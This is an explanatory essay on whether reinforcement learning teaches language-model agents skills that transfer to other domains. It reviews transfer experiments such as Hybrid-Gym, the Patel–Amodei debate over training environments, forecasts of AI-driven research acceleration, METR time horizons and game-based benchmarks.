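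In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on math. Reinforcement learning raised its average score by 26 points on math tests, 21 on four other reasoning tests, and 8 on four tests that need little reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions also helped with reasoning, but it lowered the average on the tests that need little reasoning by 25 points.

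Two thirds of the transfer to other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The SFT model scored even higher on that test. The starting model had only been pretrained, so much of this gain may have come from learning to answer questions properly.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached the opposite conclusion with models that could already follow instructions. They compared 18 published models before and after RL training. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains that RL had covered and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. The researchers then trained copies of one small model on math, code, or questions about subjects such as law and medicine. Overall, none made a statistically significant gain outside its own domain. Math training helped with code, but neither math nor code training helped with the other subjects.

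Differences between the starting models may explain much of the disagreement. A model that has only been pretrained can pick up basic habits from math training that help with almost any question, while a model that already has those habits gains little. The same should apply to agents, which is a reason to be careful about large held-out gains when the starting model is weak. Tests on single questions also can't show whether the ability to recover from errors transfers.

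### Training the parts of coding work

If agents need certain skills in many kinds of work, a developer could train those skills directly. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Gym*, did this for coding. They found that agents spend about 70% of their actions on reasoning, exploring the repository and writing code, none of which requires a working installation of the software. They then designed four tasks around these activities:

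- Find a function from a description and add a comment to it.
- Find the code responsible for a reported bug and leave a plan for the fix.
- Find everything that a given function calls.
- Rewrite a function whose body is missing.

The agents learned by imitating about 4,500 trajectories from stronger models, with no RL. The table compares the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with those of SWE-Gym, an existing set of 491 trajectories, all bug fixes. All figures are percentages.

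| Measure | Before | After SWE-Gym | After Hybrid-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 7.0 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| Writing tests (SWT-Bench Verified) | 9.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |
| Building libraries (Commit-0 Lite) | 8.3 | 9.6 | 13.5 |
| Bug-fixing attempts without a loop | 70.6 | 76.2 | 98.2 |

Training on bug fixing made the agent worse at writing tests, while training on the parts the tasks share improved all three kinds of work. The Hybrid-Gym set is about nine times as large as the bug-fixing set, but size doesn't explain the whole difference. A smaller model scored 12.8% on bug fixing after training on about 500 trajectories of finding functions, compared with 10.6% after training on about 500 trajectories of fixing bugs.

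The last row fits poorly with Yao and colleagues' division of labor. A loop here means repeating the same action three times in a row. That is a behavior, and SFT alone almost eliminated it, so SFT can evidently teach behaviors as well as skills.

Other studies suggest that practicing skills separately often doesn't teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two math skills through RL usually failed at problems that required both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model to solve chains of three to five problems only if its SFT data had included chains of two. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, and recommends multi-step tasks over isolated drills. The *Hybrid-Gym* tasks fit that advice, since even finding a function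 takes about 29 steps of searching, reasoning and editing.

The format of the work still mattered a lot. When the researchers had the agent write its plan in a message instead of a code comment, the benefit for bug fixing fell sharply. Training on single-file programming exercises also transferred poorly, even when the exercises were placed in a dummy repository with the same tools. A model trained to imitate successful trajectories from o3-mini, which often put its reasoning and its tool calls in separate turns, stopped calling tools altogether. Joining those turns, with no other change to the data, made the trajectories useful.

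## Frontier models on unfamiliar work, and the argument over scale

In the experiments so far, researchers chose and described the extra training. The strongest models come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train in many more environments and rarely disclose which ones. Arguments about what those models have learned therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as what the companies buy and how the models perform on tasks they probably weren't trained on.

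### Paying to teach Excel

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, made a case against transfer in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* by pointing to the companies' spending on training environments. Businesses build these environments to teach models to navigate a browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use.

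Patel gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. But each lab prepares its slides differently, and Patel argues that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for every small part of their job.

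Patel considered the reply that it is cheaper to teach a skill once, in training, than to have every copy of a model learn it at work. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but not for the company-specific knowledge that most jobs require. That concession weakens his argument, because spreadsheets are common tools too, and a company would have reason to buy an Excel environment even if its models could learn Excel by themselves in an afternoon. The purchases show that the training is worth its price, but not whether it teaches general agency or habits tied to the environment.

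Patel put the objection to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that Anthropic does not build environments to cover every skill, and compared the environments to the text used in pretraining. As he recalled it, GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting that text did little to improve its predictions of other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and began to generalize. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, a crude linear regression that it had never seen in that form. Amodei expects the same from RL as training spreads from math contests to code and then to many other tasks.

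This fits the published experiments in which scores kept rising as developers added environments. But Amodei was mostly making a forecast. He said that models already show "substantial generalization" from tasks with a checkable result to tasks without one, but he gave no figures, and his company sells the models. He also said that researchers had measured a held-out gain for pretraining, by testing how well a model trained on one kind of text predicted other kinds, but he offered no such measurement for RL.

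### How far the comparison with pretraining goes

Somebody has to build each RL environment, whereas the web text OpenAI used to train GPT-2 already existed. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) estimated that, for $1 billion, a large company could buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Even 100,000 is more than 50 times the number DeepSeek generated for V3.2. But the environments would be less varied than their number suggests, because builders often produce many similar ones in one batch.

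Redwood Research also doubted that better environments would cause a sudden jump in ability, because companies had been improving their environments all along and the existing trend already included the benefit. The essay counts scaling up pretraining as possibly one of two huge breaks in the trend over about 20 years, and does not consider RL a comparable break. On that account, RL had not had its GPT-2 moment by 2025. Generalization could still have been growing gradually, which would be harder to notice.

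A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AI progress* made a comparison much like Amodei's, suggesting that RL in enough varied environments might give models agency, much as pretraining gave them common sense. An agent could then work out how to handle a new situation, keeping notes as it went.

The same comment describes a second route, which needs hardly any transfer. A company could run tens of thousands of copies of a model, notice which skills they lack, and have them build environments to teach those skills. Learning each skill might take a thousand times as much data as a person needs, but the copies could collect that data so quickly that together they would still learn new jobs faster than people. This would not work for skills that nobody can practice a thousand times, such as winning a war.

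If the second route works, it matters less whether training transfers, because training can be extended to cover the tasks people want done. DeepSeek's and Agent-World's models have already built environments. The quality of such environments may be the main limit, since Yao and colleagues found many faulty verifiers in one synthetic collection.

### The exchange under *A Bear Case*

Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that RL would make language models reliable tools for some fixed environments, but that the models would "reliably fall flat on their faces" outside those environments. Ruthenis pictures a model's competence as separate points, each covering a problem from the training data and its close neighbors. On this picture, a model can be excellent at one task and bad at a very similar one, even though any person who can do the first can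 do the second.

In the comments, one reader answered that many diverse RL environments should produce general-purpose agency. The two quickly agreed that their dispute was over whether agents are getting better at staying on track as a task moves further from anything they have memorized. The reader thought agents probably were and would keep improving.

Ruthenis expected some transfer, but only "fixed-horizon" agency. He had thought reasoning models would discover a compact method that let them reason productively for as long as a problem required. Instead, each generation seemed to have a limit, and extending it took another round of scaling. He expected agents to follow the same pattern, with slightly longer tasks requiring steeply more computation.

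Almost every result in the earlier experiments fits the milder position, that there is some transfer up to a limit, but the post's wording is too strong for those results. An agent trained on office work got better at fixing software, and one trained on invented websites got better at using an image editor. The BabyAI agent did fall flat on a shopping site, but such collapses were the exception.

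Another reader distinguished two kinds of long task. In the first, someone new could take over after weeks of work by having a short conversation with the previous worker and looking at their notes. This reader expected future models to manage such tasks, since everything needed at each step is either general knowledge or written down. The second kind is harder because it depends on many connected facts about one company or codebase, which a person absorbs over months. Ruthenis doubted that many real tasks are as easy to hand over as the first kind, and added that even on those an agent has to know what to keep and what to discard.

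Nearly every benchmark that researchers have used to measure transfer starts the agent with a written request and no history, so a newcomer could take over the task. Even SWE-Marathon's huge projects start from a specification. An agent could therefore transfer well across these benchmarks and still be poor at work that depends on months of accumulated context.

Part of the post is now out of date. Ruthenis expected that longer reasoning would not solve mathematics, and wrote that if it did, his other predictions might be invalid. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026 and that, within a couple of months, AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven chosen in 2000 for their importance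 and difficulty.

His forecast for mathematics was too pessimistic. The results are weaker evidence against his claim about environments, because he expected RL to work best where checking is easy, and a program can check a proof. But such a proof requires a very long chain of dependent steps, which is hard to reconcile with the post's view that models had not improved at staying on target since GPT-3.5.

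### What changed Patel's mind

Patel (2026) wrote in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that models are much better at well-defined problems than at asking new questions, but he thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. A developer can test a new training recipe by running it, and a recipe that works is valuable even if nobody understands why.

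He also cites signs that AI is already speeding up its own development. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

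Patel still has not conceded that RL teaches transferable agency. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published later that month, he calls current models narrow. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he says, "but it can't be my video editor." He now argues that narrow skill at AI research is enough for recursive self-improvement, because an AI with that skill could find the general learning methods that current models lack.

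A year earlier, in December 2025, he had rejected this argument. He called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to build general AI, and compared the plan to losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. He has since changed his mind about what narrow skill can lead to, but his view of what RL teaches has changed much less.

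Patel does argue for generality in one way, by pointing out that breakthroughs spread. The transformer, the network design behind language models, was first used for translation, and reasoning models began with high-school mathematics and simple coding. Both are now useful in many domains. However, a training method can be general even if the models it produces are not. If developers applied the method that worked on math contests to fresh data in each new domain, its success there would not show that practice on math contests makes an agent better at using a website.

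The same distinction applies to other forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives it around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about how much AI could speed up AI research with a fixed supply of computing power. Kokotajlo expects current weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, to disappear after AI research is automated, so even his earlier date doesn't depend on today's RL removing them.

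### A test on private work

A company can't easily train a model on tasks that another organization keeps private. Suppose a research group gave a frontier model tasks from its private files, graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and found that the model fell short, mostly because it submitted its first draft of each research note without revising it.

That result would count against transferable agency, because long tasks are supposed to teach agents to check and revise their work. It would resemble the confirmation bias that Xi and colleagues found in their small agents, even though a frontier model has presumably had far more practice.

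But the failure could have a more specific cause. An agent that fixes software can run the tests and try again when one fails. A research note has no tests, so the agent has to judge its own draft. If it can't tell when a draft has improved, a second attempt will seem pointless. The agent may have a general habit of revising whenever a check fails, and still stop after one attempt when it can't recognize the failure.

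A good score would also be ambiguous. The group's tasks might consist of gathering data, analyzing it and writing up the findings, all of which a company could train its model to do in other environments. The test would also compare a finished model with people, so it couldn't separate what RL added from what the model already knew.

### Games without instructions

Performance on work tasks depends on both the ability to learn and knowledge of the subject. Patel suggests measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, which depends less on prior knowledge. People learn new games quickly, and he considers this one of the main differences between them and current models.

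ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark built around this idea. The agent enters a small game without instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things. Comparing its action count with a person's gives an estimate of how efficiently it learns. The agent can't do well by remembering a guide to the game, and it has to explore before it can plan, so the benchmark comes closer to testing transferable agency than a set of new software bugs does.

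A test made of unfamiliar games can lose its value once developers prepare for it. A company could generate thousands of small games with hidden rules and train on those. A high score could then come from familiarity with how designers of such games think, much as agents in CoinRun did well by running to the right.

A low score is also ambiguous. Chen, Zhu and colleagues' Sokoban agents seemed to plan poorly partly because they didn't understand what was on the board. A frontier model could have a similar problem with a screen full of colored squares.

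Erdil predicts that AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, by the end of 2027. The forecast doesn't limit how much practice the AI gets, so a model that had played each game for thousands of hours in training would fulfill it without transferring anything from one game to another. Patel's measure avoids this problem by counting the time from first contact.

### Task length in different domains

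METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Thomas Kwa warns in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that the time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in 20 minutes, or it might never finish.

METR's original study used mostly software and research tasks. Kwa notes that horizons in different domains differ by orders of magnitude. METR's estimates have typically been uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, and by more for recent models, so measurement error is unlikely to explain differences that large.

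This is hard to reconcile with the view that long-horizon agency is a single ability. If it were, an agent that can plan, check and recover over hours of programming should be able to do the same over hours of other work. At the least, nobody should quote a horizon measured on software as the length of task that a model can handle in general.

But agents with the same planning ability can have very different horizons. If errors compound at a constant rate, an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task. At 90% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of only about 7 steps. Suppose an agent plans equally well in a terminal and on a screen, but gets 99.9% of its steps right in the terminal and misreads the screen once in every ten clicks. Its horizon would be about 100 times shorter on the screen, even with no difference in agency.

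The gap between domains therefore can't show whether agency transfers. Changes in the horizons from one model to the next would be more informative. If a developer added only software environments and the horizon for spreadsheet work doubled as well, something must have carried over. Outsiders can't run this test because they see successive models without knowing what changed in the training.

### Scores that rise together

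If models have a general ability, those that are good at fixing software should also score well on browsing and office work. Kwa mentions that models' results are correlated, which makes a comparison between two models somewhat more certain than the estimate of either model's horizon.

However, test scores can be correlated without any transfer between domains. If a company doubles its coding, browsing and office environments every year, and each kind of training helps only in its own domain, every new model will still beat the previous one on all three kinds of test. The scores will be almost perfectly correlated. Larger models and better pretraining data also make scores rise together.

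A better analysis would remove this shared trend and test whether a model that is unusually good at coding for its generation is also unusually good at browsing. Even if it is, the reason might be that its developer buys good training environments for both. The experiments on small models don't have this problem, because SA-SWE-32B and the model it started from differ only in the software training.

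Departures from the trend can still be informative. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews a set of forecasts for the year and judges that mathematics is well ahead of them, while logistics and video are roughly on track.

Any sensible forecast already allows for general improvement, so the difference suggests that something helped mathematics but not logistics. But this is one forecaster's impression, and the forecast for mathematics may just have been too cautious.

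### What undisclosed training hides

Outsiders can't calculate a transfer ratio for frontier models because they don't know which tests are held-in. A new shopping site is a distant test for an agent that trained on bug fixing but a near one for an agent that trained on 500 shopping sites, and outsiders can't tell from a high score which kind of test it was. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the agent may lack a fact about the subject or be using a harness that suits it badly.

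A single disclosure about a model's training can help a lot in judging whether its performance is evidence of transfer. Successive versions of Claude have played a Pokémon game in a public broadcast, apparently with improving results. In an online discussion, a skeptic dismissed this as evidence of transfer, assuming that companies train on any test that people talk about. Another participant pointed to a statement on the broadcast's page that Claude has never been trained to play any Pokémon game, and the skeptic accepted it.

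The statement rules out direct practice, the simplest explanation. It leaves open whether Claude trained on other games, and Claude could have read some of the web's many Pokémon guides in pretraining. The software around the model has also been elaborate. Still, the statement changed what readers could infer from the scores, which higher scores alone would not have done.

The same skeptic had guessed that improvement on tasks without a verifier is less than 10% of the improvement on tasks with one. Two of the narrow training experiments produced similar ratios, 8% and 11%, but they measured transfer between environments, not from checkable to uncheckable work. The skeptic also admitted that outsiders can't test the guess, because they don't know which tasks belong in the denominator.

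Skeptics can fairly point out that models able to solve Millennium Prize problems still can't do the work of Patel's video editor. But this doesn't show that RL taught those models only local habits, since they might have done much worse without it. People who expect transfer can fairly claim that frontier models do much work for which nobody is likely to have built a matching environment. To credit the breadth of RL training for this, as Amodei does, they would also have to rule out pretraining and sheer coverage as explanations, and the companies have not published the information needed to check.
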